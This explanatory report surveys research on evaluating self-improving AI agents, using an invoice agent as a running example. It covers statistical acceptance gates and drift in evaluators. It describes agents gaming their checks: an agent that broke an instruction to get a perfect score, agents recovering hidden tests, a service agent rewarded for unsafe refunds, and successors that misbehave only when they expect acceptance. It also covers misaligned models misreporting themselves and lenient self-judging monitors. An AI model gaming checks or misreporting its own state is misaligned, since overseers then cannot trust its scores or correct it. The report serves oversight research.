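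The decline can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembers past conversations and the ratings it received, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Ten queries is a small test, but the timing matters for anyone who approves a system once and then lets it learn, because a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

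In all three experiments, the researchers found the problem by running a safety test that the loop did not use. The loop's own measure of success did not reward safety, and in the refund case it rewarded the agent for becoming less safe.

### Intent, and what changes with stronger systems

None of these experiments shows that an agent set out to defeat its check. Agent 114 comes closest, because it broke an explicit instruction and got a perfect score as a result, but careless tidying would explain its change to the code as well as a plan to cheat would. Roesner and Kohno did intend harm, since they played an attacker who supplies the benchmark. Their agents only had to learn what the benchmark rewarded, and a careless author could presumably write one with the same effect. The misses in Cao and colleagues' programs and the safety losses in Shao and colleagues' agents needed no bad intent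 from anyone.

Similar failures are therefore reasonable to expect in stronger systems, even ones that are not trying to deceive anybody. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often such failures would occur. The case of agent 114 comes from one run with a model from 2024, and Roesner and Kohno chose their main fault after trying several that worked less well or not at all. Commercial developers may also have reviewers and tests that these research systems lacked.

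Some evidence suggests that stronger models would do better. Codex wrote good checks once it knew what they were for, while the open models mostly did not. Self-improvement can also improve conduct. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop that keeps the signal an agent optimises during a task separate from the score used to select agents. The researchers measured how often agents gamed the score on a kind of programming task that was not used in selection. The first agent did so in 55% of 38 cases, a later one in 39%, and a still later one in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is encouraging but weak evidence, and the researchers could not tell which modifications had caused it.

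Other results suggest the opposite. Sonnet 4.5 resisted the flawed benchmark in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine but not in SICA or Hyperagents, so the surrounding system mattered as well as the model. In Hyperagents, the weaker models Roesner and Kohno tried could not produce working improvements, so they could not pick up the fault either. When Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models memories of past successes that favoured a harmful shortcut, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to take it, despite its strong general abilities, and GPT-5 was the least likely.

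These experiments also provide little evidence about a system whose training changes both its conduct and how it judges that conduct. Most of these systems kept the model's weights fixed and changed only the scaffold. Shao and colleagues did test models trained on self-generated data, and these became less safe, but separate judges scored them.

Checks may also be harder to hide from more capable models. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno noticed that Sonnet 4.5 was recovering the hidden tests and reference solutions from the version history of the files it had to work on. The leak came from the way Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine set up their tasks, and the Hyperagents team confirmed it. The models in the original experiments may never have exploited the leak, so a developer who tested only with those models could have concluded that the answers were hidden.

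## Asking the changed model to judge itself

Suppose the invoice agent retrains its model on records of past work, and the same model also judges the nightly log. Retraining may have changed how the model judges as well as how it acts, so the company needs to know how far it can trust the model's evaluation of itself.

The cheapest check would be to ask the model whether it has changed, and several groups of researchers have tested how well models answer.

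### What fine-tuned models report

Most research on this question uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a habit, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions, without naming it. The models could then describe the habit without any examples of it in the prompt.

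In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked whether models also notice a broader change. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to repair each model by training it on correct answers or secure code.

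At each stage, they measured conduct and self-description separately. For conduct, they gave the model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, collected ten answers to each, and kept the worst. For self-description, they asked the model whether it was harmless or harmful in four ways: choosing a word, giving a number, marking a rating scale, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one trait. The model saw no examples of its own answers, and they alternated the order of the options. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1.

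| Stage | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After repair with correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After repair with secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, self-ratings tended to rise with harm, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that self-reports carry some information.

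In the third row, the largest model's harm score fell to 0.18 after the repair, so the two smaller ones must have averaged about 0.55, down from about 0.67. Their self-ratings fell even though their harm scores were still high. A company that retrained a faulty agent and then asked it whether the fault was gone could easily get the wrong answer.

Some misaligned models judge themselves aligned even before any repair. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of the open model Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad advice or code. They then asked each copy 150 times whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The copies trained on bad financial, medical and extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of runs. The copies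 trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively. If these six were typical of misaligned models, and aligned models always chose the aligned description, that choice would lower a 10% risk of misalignment only to about 5%.

The wording of the question mattered. On graded self-ratings like those in the GPT-4.1 experiment, the three copies that called themselves aligned scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. These scores reflected the change, but a company would notice it only if it had asked the original model the same questions and compared the results.

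Weckauff and colleagues suggest that such a model may be answering in character. A malicious assistant would call itself malicious, and a model can continue that pattern without access to its own workings. Its answer would then be wrong whenever training changes its behaviour but not its self-description. In a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, the researchers found that the patterns for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly independent. Training models first on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious also led them to later rate themselves as more misaligned, with almost no change in how often they gave harmful answers.

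Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that a very small addition to a model's weights is enough to make it describe itself accurately, and that this ability is specific to a domain. An agent that correctly reports a new habit in its coding may therefore be unable to give a useful report of how it handles invoices.

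These researchers all chose training data that would produce a marked change. Routine training has subtler side effects, which models seem to be much worse at reporting. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety research. They compared each model's answers to 1,523 harmful requests with those of the model it came from, and asked the fine-tuned model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in each category of harm.

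Among the models reserved for testing, those based on Qwen3-14B answered correctly 12.9% of the time and those based on Gemma3-12B 29.4% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33.3%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6% for the Qwen models and 53.7% for the Gemma models. The models presumably gave much the same answer whatever had happened to them. The invoice company's position is closest to this one, because its training run has an ordinary purpose and any harm is a side effect.

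### Training a model to report on itself

A model may fail to report a habit because nobody has trained it to. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to give each a known habit. They then trained a single small add-on, the adapter, to make any of the copies describe its own habit. They could then attach the adapter to a new copy whose habits they didn't know.

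Without the adapter, models of three sizes described their habits correctly less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. With it, the rate rose with model size, from 37.7% for the smallest to 77.3% for the largest. The researchers also tried the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a worrying behaviour and not confess it. An investigating agent with access to the adapter had ten guesses at each behaviour and found it 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method.

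The reports were incomplete. One test model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the scores of a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. With the adapter, the test model admitted to 16 of 52, up from 2 without the adapter, but it never stated the aim behind them. False alarms were also common. In a search for models that deliberately underperform, two models that did so confessed in 33.0% of their responses with the adapter, and comparable models that did not do so confessed in 15.8% of theirs.

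Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two behaviours. It reported them 22% and 26% of the time when the model had acquired them after the adapter's training, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the model they trained the adapter on already had them. This is a further difficulty for self-modifying systems, because an adapter trained on last month's invoice agent would probably be worse at finding faults the agent already had then than faults it acquired later.

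The adapters also help less with unintended changes. Yoshida and colleagues trained two kinds to report side effects. In familiar categories of harm, the better one scored 72.6% on the Qwen models and 60.6% on the Gemma models. For new models and new categories, it scored 56.3% and 51.9%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%.

An adapter that people train on known examples and keep out of the agent's reach is more like a measuring instrument than a self-report. It belongs in the trusted base, and it needs its own tests after each update because the model it reads has changed.

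### Leniency towards its own work

The company could ask the model to judge particular actions instead of asking what it is like. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested ten models as judges of code and of actions such as forwarding emails. They kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared. In the baseline, the user presented it to the model in a new conversation. In the other formats, the model rated the action in the same reply that contained it, or when asked about it in the next message.

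GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each was to be correct, and the researchers tested whether the fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated fixes in a new conversation, it had a 0.99 chance of rating a working fix above a failing one. The chance was 0.92 when it rated the fix in the message after writing it, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failed fixes, which a check is meant to catch.

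The effect on decisions can be larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that appeared as its own earlier work, when that code followed a malicious instruction planted in the project's files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after it had leaked the document. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

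Telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied authorship, and it was usually strongest when the model had in fact produced the work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, its accuracy stayed at 0.99 in every format. A developer who tests a judge on stored examples from other models could therefore miss the bias. Giving the model more time to reason did not consistently reduce it.

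Moving the work into a new conversation is an easy remedy, and the invoice company should adopt it, but it doesn't address self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Khullar and colleagues cite evidence that models prefer familiar text and that this preference extends to output from related models. Some of this preference may be legitimate, because a stronger model may have written the better answer. A new conversation also can't undo a change that training has made to the model's standards.

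### Anthropic's assessments of its own line

Anthropic uses Claude in evaluations and safety audits, according to its prospectus, and has also used its models to measure its own progress. In September 2026, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude performs. The company notes that its own models made the ratings.

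The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for work with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic rated 26% of the work in August at AL4, up from under 1% in February. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated no area of work at AL5.

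The headline figure depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. A rater that became slightly more likely to label direction as "supervision" could move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4 even if nobody's job had changed. It is unclear which way a biased model would err, because crediting Claude with more of the work makes the company's progress look both more impressive and more alarming.

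Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that every action passes through an automated monitor, which in August blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. The monitor's low blocking rate could result from a good monitor watching well-behaved agents or a lenient monitor watching badly behaved ones. If the monitor and the agents come from the same model family, a change to that family could affect both.

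People's reports about a model can also be poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. One problem was a survey about the use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

METR, an outside reviewer, had access to a private version of the August report and to other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A somewhat lenient assessor could most easily go wrong on a finer judgement like this second one.

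These reviews concerned risk and the speed of research, and do not establish how accurate the index's ratings are. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its internal risk teams' and have them monitor such measurements. The evaluators could, for example, rate a sample of the same records by hand and count the disagreements.

### Three possible judges

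To judge the result of the training run, the invoice company could use the new model, a saved copy of the old one, or a model from another developer that judges both. Suppose each judge gets the same log in a new conversation.

| Judge | Errors it may share with the new model | Where it may be too weak |
|---|---|---|
| The new model | Those the update introduced and those it inherited | It can usually follow the work, but may not recognise what is wrong with it |
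| The old model | Those both had before the update | Work that depends on skills the update added |
| An unrelated model, judging both | Those common to models with similar training data | The company's own rules and tools, or any work beyond its ability |

The new model is best placed to understand its own code, which matters if the agent has become much more capable, but that understanding doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. When Weckauff and colleagues showed fine-tuned models their own answers, the models rated the harmful ones as less harmful than an outside judge did, and the harmless ones as more harmful. They made the same errors with other models' answers. This looks more like poor judgement than favouritism, and the researchers note that it could just be a tendency to choose middling scores.

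The old model's advantage is that the latest update hasn't changed it. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, Vaugrante and colleagues used the original GPT-4.1 to score harm, and it still found plenty in the repaired smaller models, whose own ratings had fallen. But the fine-tuning had not made those models more capable, and their harmful answers were in plain language. If an update makes the invoice agent a much better programmer, the old model may not understand the tools the agent writes, and so may approve a bad one or reject a good one. The old model will also tend to accept faults it shares, and it may favour the work of a closely related model.

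The company would also have to decide which old model to keep as the judge. If each version judges only the next, the judge changes along with the agent, and many small changes can add up to a large one that no single check measured. Always using the version the company first approved avoids this problem, but that version falls further behind the agent in ability with every update.

An unrelated model shares the least with the agent, but that isn't always an advantage. In the bug-fixing experiment, GPT-5 in a new conversation judged its own fixes as accurately as Claude Sonnet 4 judged them. But whether a fix works is a question of fact, and both models were good at answering it. Independence should matter more when training has shifted the standard the model applies, as with an agent that now treats a standing approval as permission. Even then, models from two developers may have learned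 the same loose idea of permission from similar data.

It is better to have the unrelated model judge both versions than only the new one. If it misunderstands the company's rule, it will probably do so both times, so a difference between its verdicts is more likely to come from a change in the agent. This assumes that the model can follow both versions' work equally well. If the new version's work is too hard for it, the verdicts may differ for that reason alone.

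The company can also run all three and investigate the cases where they disagree. If the new model approves a transfer that the other two reject, the training run may have relaxed its standard. If only the old model objects, it may have noticed a real change or failed to understand an improvement, and someone must read the transfer to find out which.

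## Accepting an update by testing it

The invoice company could avoid depending on an evaluator that changes by settling on a test before any update takes place. For example, it could write a program that runs each proposed successor on sample invoices and accepts or rejects it, and store the program where the agent can't edit it. Later training runs couldn't make the program more lenient, but it could still make errors, some of which would remain however carefully the company wrote it.

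### A successor that runs the gate on itself

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit on all automatic gates of this kind. They treat every version of an agent as a computer program. The gate is a program $V$ that takes the current version $p$ and a candidate $q$ and always halts, with $V(p,q)=1$ to accept the candidate or $V(p,q)=0$ to reject it. Each version has a true score $J$, which can depend on everything the program would ever do, so it may not be computable. The proof uses a simple score, where $J$ is 1 if the program, started on the input 0, eventually halts and outputs 1, and $J$ is 0 otherwise.

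A perfect gate would be sound, meaning that it accepts $q$ only if $J(q) > J(p)$. It would also be complete, meaning that it accepts every $q$ with $J(q) > J(p)$. Theorem 1 states that no gate that always halts is both sound and complete for all pairs of programs. The proof assumes that such a gate exists and builds a candidate on which it fails:

1. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$.
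2. Let $q$ be a program that first runs the gate on the pair $(p, q)$. If the gate accepts, $q$ outputs 0. If the gate rejects, $q$ outputs 1. Because the gate always halts, so does $q$.
3. If the gate accepts $q$, then $J(q) = 0$. The candidate is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound.
4. If the gate rejects $q$, then $J(q) = 1$. The candidate is better than $p$, so the gate is not complete.

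Step 2 requires a program that can use its own code as an input. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, and Thompson's self-printing program is a simple example. The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

The theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. Either property is possible alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting every update or complete by accepting every one. A more useful gate requires a proof that the successor is better, which keeps it sound but makes it miss some real improvements. A company that worries more about a leak than about a lost improvement may find that acceptable. The theorem also doesn't imply that self-improvement is impossible, or that no gate works well on the updates an agent is likely to propose. It doesn't apply to a gate that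 consults a person, although people make mistakes too.

Much of this was already known. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Once $p$ is fixed, "better than $p$" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and a second theorem about an easier task. In this task, the program only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and it may read the code that generates the list. This is also impossible, because the generator can put a self-referring candidate first and fill the rest of the list with copies of the old version.

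Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help. Suppose such a gate always halts and gives the right verdict with a probability of at least two thirds on every pair. A deterministic program could then work through every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. That program would be sound and complete, which Theorem 1 rules out.

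Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for the agent to write the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists, so the gate can't guarantee correct verdicts on all updates. Hiding the code is still worth doing, though the protection tends to weaken over time because an agent can learn to predict the gate's verdicts from past ones or from a reviewer's comments. Agent 114 defeated its detector even though the code was hidden.

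A routine update to the invoice agent is unlikely to contain a program like $q$. The nearest realistic case is a successor that can predict the verdict and misbehaves only when it expects to be accepted. For most updates, the limits of the test are a more immediate problem.

### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

Real tests have time limits, and Moser and colleagues show that these limits restore a weaker form of the guarantee. Suppose the gate tests at most $B$ proposals, allows a fixed time for generating each one, and runs each candidate for at most $T$ steps. The measured score $J_T$ is 1 if the candidate outputs 1 within those $T$ steps. The gate can run every proposal and return the first whose measured score beats the current version's. It always halts, returns a candidate only if it improves the measured score, and finds an improvement if any of the $B$ proposals is one.

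The self-referring candidate no longer works because the gate takes more than $T$ steps to run, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself runs out of time and scores 0. But the guarantee now covers the measured score, which can rise while the true score falls.

The example extends the score from one task to six. The true score is the number of tasks the agent would eventually get right, while the measured score counts only those it gets right within the time limit. The original agent solves all six, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update makes the agent fast at one task it used to solve slowly and makes it fail another.

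| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly measures a higher score each time and accepts all three updates, which halve the true score. Nobody has tampered with anything, and no version refers to itself or to the gate. Comparing the last version with the original instead of with its predecessor wouldn't reveal the loss either, because the measured score has risen from 0 to 3.

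A longer time limit would reveal it. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the limit short for routine updates and occasionally retesting with a much longer one. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests. Harm can also occur after a test ends. If the invoice company tests each successor for an hour, it will miss a transfer that the successor schedules for the end of the month.

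### Small errors over many updates

A gate that samples the agent's behaviour also makes errors by chance, and these add up over a long series of updates. The numbers that follow are an illustration. Suppose the gate has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a bad successor at each of 100 updates, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

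To keep the total below 5%, the company can allow each update a 0.05% chance of error. This works even if the errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

Now suppose that a successor is acceptable if it breaks the no-data rule on fewer than 0.1% of invoices, and that the gate accepts it only if it handles $n$ test invoices without a breach. An unacceptable successor then has at most a $0.999^n$ chance of passing. The gate needs enough test invoices to bring $0.999^n$ down to the permitted error.

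| | One update | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted chance of a wrong acceptance, per update | 5% | 0.05% |
| Clean trials needed per update | about 3,000 | about 7,600 |
| Trials in total, with new invoices each time | about 3,000 | about 760,000 |
| Chance that a successor with a true breach rate of 0.05% passes | 22% | 2% |

Reducing the permitted error to one hundredth of its size takes only about two and a half times as many trials. The bigger problem, shown in the last row, is that a successor with half the permitted breach rate would nearly always fail the stricter test, because one breach in 7,600 invoices is enough to reject it. To tolerate a few breaches, the company would have to test still more invoices.

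Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, turn this kind of accounting into a general procedure. Their version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts statistical evidence in place of a proof, and sets an error budget for the agent's whole series of updates. If the total is 5%, attempt number $k$ may receive

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting an update, the tenth about 0.045%, and the total never exceeds 5% however long the agent keeps trying. Rejected candidates also use up this error budget. With probability at least 95%, every accepted update is then a real improvement by the chosen measure. This guarantee requires each test to be valid given everything that came before, and the evaluator, test data and budget record to be out of the candidate's reach.

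In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. When the gate used a quick screen of eight task pairs, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one harmful update. With the error budget, no run accepted a harmful or neutral update, but the gate needed about nine times as many comparisons.

A simpler gate that allowed each update a 5% error also made no mistakes in that experiment, and it used slightly fewer resources. In another set of simulations, the budget cut the share of runs that wrongly accepted an update from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates that had no effect, and it also accepted fewer useful updates. The budget's guarantee is therefore a stronger reason to use it than these experiments are.

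The test becomes more likely to reject useful updates as the series goes on. In the simulations, a successor that won 55% of its comparisons with the old version had a 29% chance of passing a test with a fixed 5% error level, but under a 5% chance at the tenth attempt with a shrinking error budget. No test with the tenth attempt's error level and at most 512 comparisons could have passed it more than 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions, including a bound on how much evidence each test can provide, the gate will accept only finitely many updates, even if the agent keeps proposing improvements forever.

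### Reusing the same test cases

The 760,000 trials would require new invoices for every update, and few companies would have that many with known correct answers. A self-improving agent usually reuses one test set, which makes its results misleading. If the agent can see which invoices it got wrong, it can learn to handle those and make no errors on the test without becoming more reliable on new ones.

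*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured what happens when agents reuse a small test set and keep any change that raises the score. Small language models revised their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems, and every revision was scored on the same 40 problems. A separate set of 120 problems showed whether the changes had really helped. When one large improvement was available, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes brought no gain on the separate problems. When no real improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random, each run still accepted 13 to 21 changes, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

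PACE replaces this gate with a kind of betting game. Both versions attempt the same problems, and the gate ignores any problem that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. It accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the gate can stop as soon as the result is clear. In the experiment with one real improvement, it accepted that change and nothing else. However, the guarantee covers each candidate separately, so errors can add up over a run. It also doesn't cover what the agent learns from earlier results on the same problems.

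*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) addresses this last difficulty. Standard statistical corrections can account for picking the best of several candidates, which favours lucky ones, and for running many tests, which makes it more likely that a candidate passes by chance. They can't correct for candidates that the agent designed in response to earlier results on the same test cases. The remedy is to keep the test set hidden and tell the agent only whether the gate accepted a candidate. The agent can still learn from a separate set of practice cases.

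The agent's next proposal can then depend on the hidden cases only through the list of past verdicts, and such lists can be counted. With $K$ candidates per round, there are $\binom{t-1}{a}K^a$ possible histories before round $t$ that contain $a$ acceptances. Sun and colleagues divide the error budget among all the histories that could have happened, including those that didn't. In round $t$, each candidate gets

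$$\delta_{t,a} = \frac{0.05}{t(t+1)\,(a+1)(a+2)\,\binom{t-1}{a}K^{a+1}}.$$

Suppose the invoice company's agent proposes one candidate per round and the gate has accepted five before round 100. There are then about 72 million possible histories, and the permitted error is roughly $1.6 \times 10^{-15}$. By the same arithmetic as before, the gate would need about 34,000 clean trials. That is several times 7,600, but the company could use the same 34,000 invoices in every round up to that point. If the gate accepted more updates, it would need a larger set.

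In a test with 200 rounds of changes to a machine-learning program, this method made no false acceptances, while up to 20.7% of acceptances under other methods were false. The final program was almost exactly as good as those produced by the best alternatives. The test used a classification task with thousands of labelled examples, which is a much easier setting than testing whether an agent keeps a rule. The guarantee also assumes that the hidden cases are a fair sample of the work the agent will do, and that they stay hidden. Sonnet 4.5's recovery of hidden tests showed that the second condition needs checking too.

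*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) casts more doubt on acceptance rules in general. It found that self-improvement loops overestimate their own progress, and that a small audit set not used to choose updates can measure by how much. Using a larger test set to choose updates improved results in some cases but had no detectable benefit in others. The paper recommends reporting the score used for selection alongside a score on separate cases with its margin of error. It does not recommend the rules it tested, including PACE, as a general remedy for reuse. The invoice company could follow this advice with little effort by setting aside a few hundred invoices now.

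### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of careful testing. A 27-billion-parameter language model carried out household tasks in a text simulation. During "nights" between periods of work, it read records of its own attempts, looked for a cause of its failures, and wrote short programs to change its weights. It could then ask for a limited number of tests.

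The software around the model ran each test on both the edited version and the previous one, using the same tasks and the same random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices a model makes while producing text. Pairing the runs removes differences in task difficulty and reduces the effect of chance. The software reported the average difference with its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an average. If the difference was within two standard errors, the software told the model that the difference was noise.

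Before each night, Fan and colleagues also reserved 300 practice tasks that the model could not request. Once per night, the model could ask for a final comparison on 256 of them. Its instructions were to keep an edit only if it clearly reduced the failure it was meant to fix and did not clearly reduce the share of tasks completed.

Over four nights, the software ran 63 paired tests and the model kept one edit. The unedited model often reasoned until it reached its token limit without acting. On the second night, after trying two other layers and then the right layer with the wrong sign, the model found an edit that shortened its replies. The edit cut the share of wasted steps by 6.3 percentage points on the reserved tasks and by 6.4 points on a further set that no night had used. On that further set, the share of attempts completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. Fan and colleagues had fixed the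 tasks, seeds and statistical test for task completion before running the model on this set. The similar reductions in wasted steps suggest that the search for a good edit had not inflated the result on the reserved tasks.

Chance alone would probably have produced some apparent successes. If no edit had any effect, about 2.3% of tests, or one or two of the 63, would still show a gain of more than two standard errors on a given measure. The final comparison guards against accepting an edit because of these chance gains or weaker ones. On the fourth night, the model completed more tasks in the practice tests, though never by more than two standard errors. It showed no gain on the reserved tasks and withdrew the edit. The comparison also ran automatically if the model ran out of turns while holding an edit. This mattered for a smaller model, which edited its weights without requesting any tests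 and withdrew the edit after the edit failed the final comparison.

The two-standard-error rule is a sensible guard against imaginary gains but a poor one against real losses. On the second night, the standard error for completed tasks was 2.1 points, so only a measured fall of more than about 4 points would have counted as clear. An edit that truly lowered completion by 2 points would have passed that part of the test about 85% of the time. Ten such edits could lower completion by 20 points, with each loss small enough to look like noise. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on updates to medical prediction software by Feng, Emerson and Simon, who call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

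A requirement that must survive every update therefore needs the opposite burden of proof: the gate should reject a successor unless the evidence shows that any loss is smaller than a stated limit. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, build such a limit into their gate. They separate the work the current agent gets wrong from the work it gets right. If the agent fails on a share $Z$ of its work, an update adds $\lambda$ to the overall score by repairing failures, and performance on the rest changes by at most $\delta$ on average, then the overall gain is at least

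$$\lambda - (1 - Z)\,\delta.$$

The gate accepts an update only if this number stays positive after allowing for measurement error. Suppose the invoice agent fails on 20% of invoices and the company allows a change of 5 points on the rest. An update must then gain more than 4 points overall (5 points on 80% of invoices) by repairing failures. After each accepted update, the company must collect this evidence again because the successor fails on different invoices.

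The acceptance rule gets harder to satisfy as the agent improves. If the agent fails on only 3% of invoices, repairing every failure would add 3 points, but the rule subtracts 4.85 points for possible losses, so no update can pass. Cai and colleagues show that a gate can accept further updates by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted loss, though smaller gains can take more testing to confirm. An average score also lets many correctly entered totals make up for one invoice sent outside the company. The company should therefore test the rule against sending data outside separately, with a limit that gains elsewhere cannot offset.

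## Telling a changed system from a changed evaluator

A gate that compares two versions of an agent on the same test works only while the company keeps that test, and sooner or later the test has to change. Once every version gets nearly full marks, the test can't distinguish a good update from a useless one. An agent that has learned to schedule transfers also needs tests its predecessor didn't. Sometimes a better test becomes available. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, a method that searches for small sets of effective tests. On one coding agent, its tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, while the tests supplied with the agent's code rejected 25.3%.

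Changing the test makes the old scores hard to interpret. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, had four AI reviewers judge the same 100 machine-written papers. The reviewers accepted 5%, 31%, 40% and 86% of them, although they ran on the same language model and differed only in the instructions and code around it. A developer who switched from the strictest reviewer to the most lenient would have seen the acceptance rate rise by 81 percentage points without any change in the papers.

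Evaluator drift is a change in scores caused by a change in the evaluator rather than in the system it scores. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the damage done by a fixed evaluator with a bias, which keeps selecting the wrong updates for as long as it is in use. Rescoring an old system with the new evaluator will reveal drift, but not a bias that both evaluators share.

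### Scoring both systems with both evaluators

Suppose the invoice company replaces its agent and its test in the same month. The old agent scored 80 out of 100 on the old test, and the new agent scores 88 on the new one. To find out where the 8 points came from, the company needs two more scores:

1. Before the update, it saves working copies of the agent and the evaluator, including their instructions, tools and settings.
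2. It runs both agents on both tests with the same tools, time limits, number of attempts and random seeds. If only the grading has changed, it can grade saved answers again without running the agents.
3. It gives any language model that does the grading a new conversation each time and doesn't tell it which agent did the work.
4. It runs at least one unchanged agent twice on the same test, to see how much scores vary when nothing has changed.
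5. It compares both agents using a protected reference, a separate test that neither agent can alter.

An evaluator can be hard to save if it calls a model hosted by another company. That company may update the model without notice, and the saved instructions will then produce different verdicts. Iacob and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

Suppose the new agent scores 76 on the old test and the old agent scores 90 on the new one. These numbers are invented.

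| | Old test | New test | Effect of changing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| New agent | 76 | 88 | +12 |
| Effect of changing the agent | −4 | −2 | |

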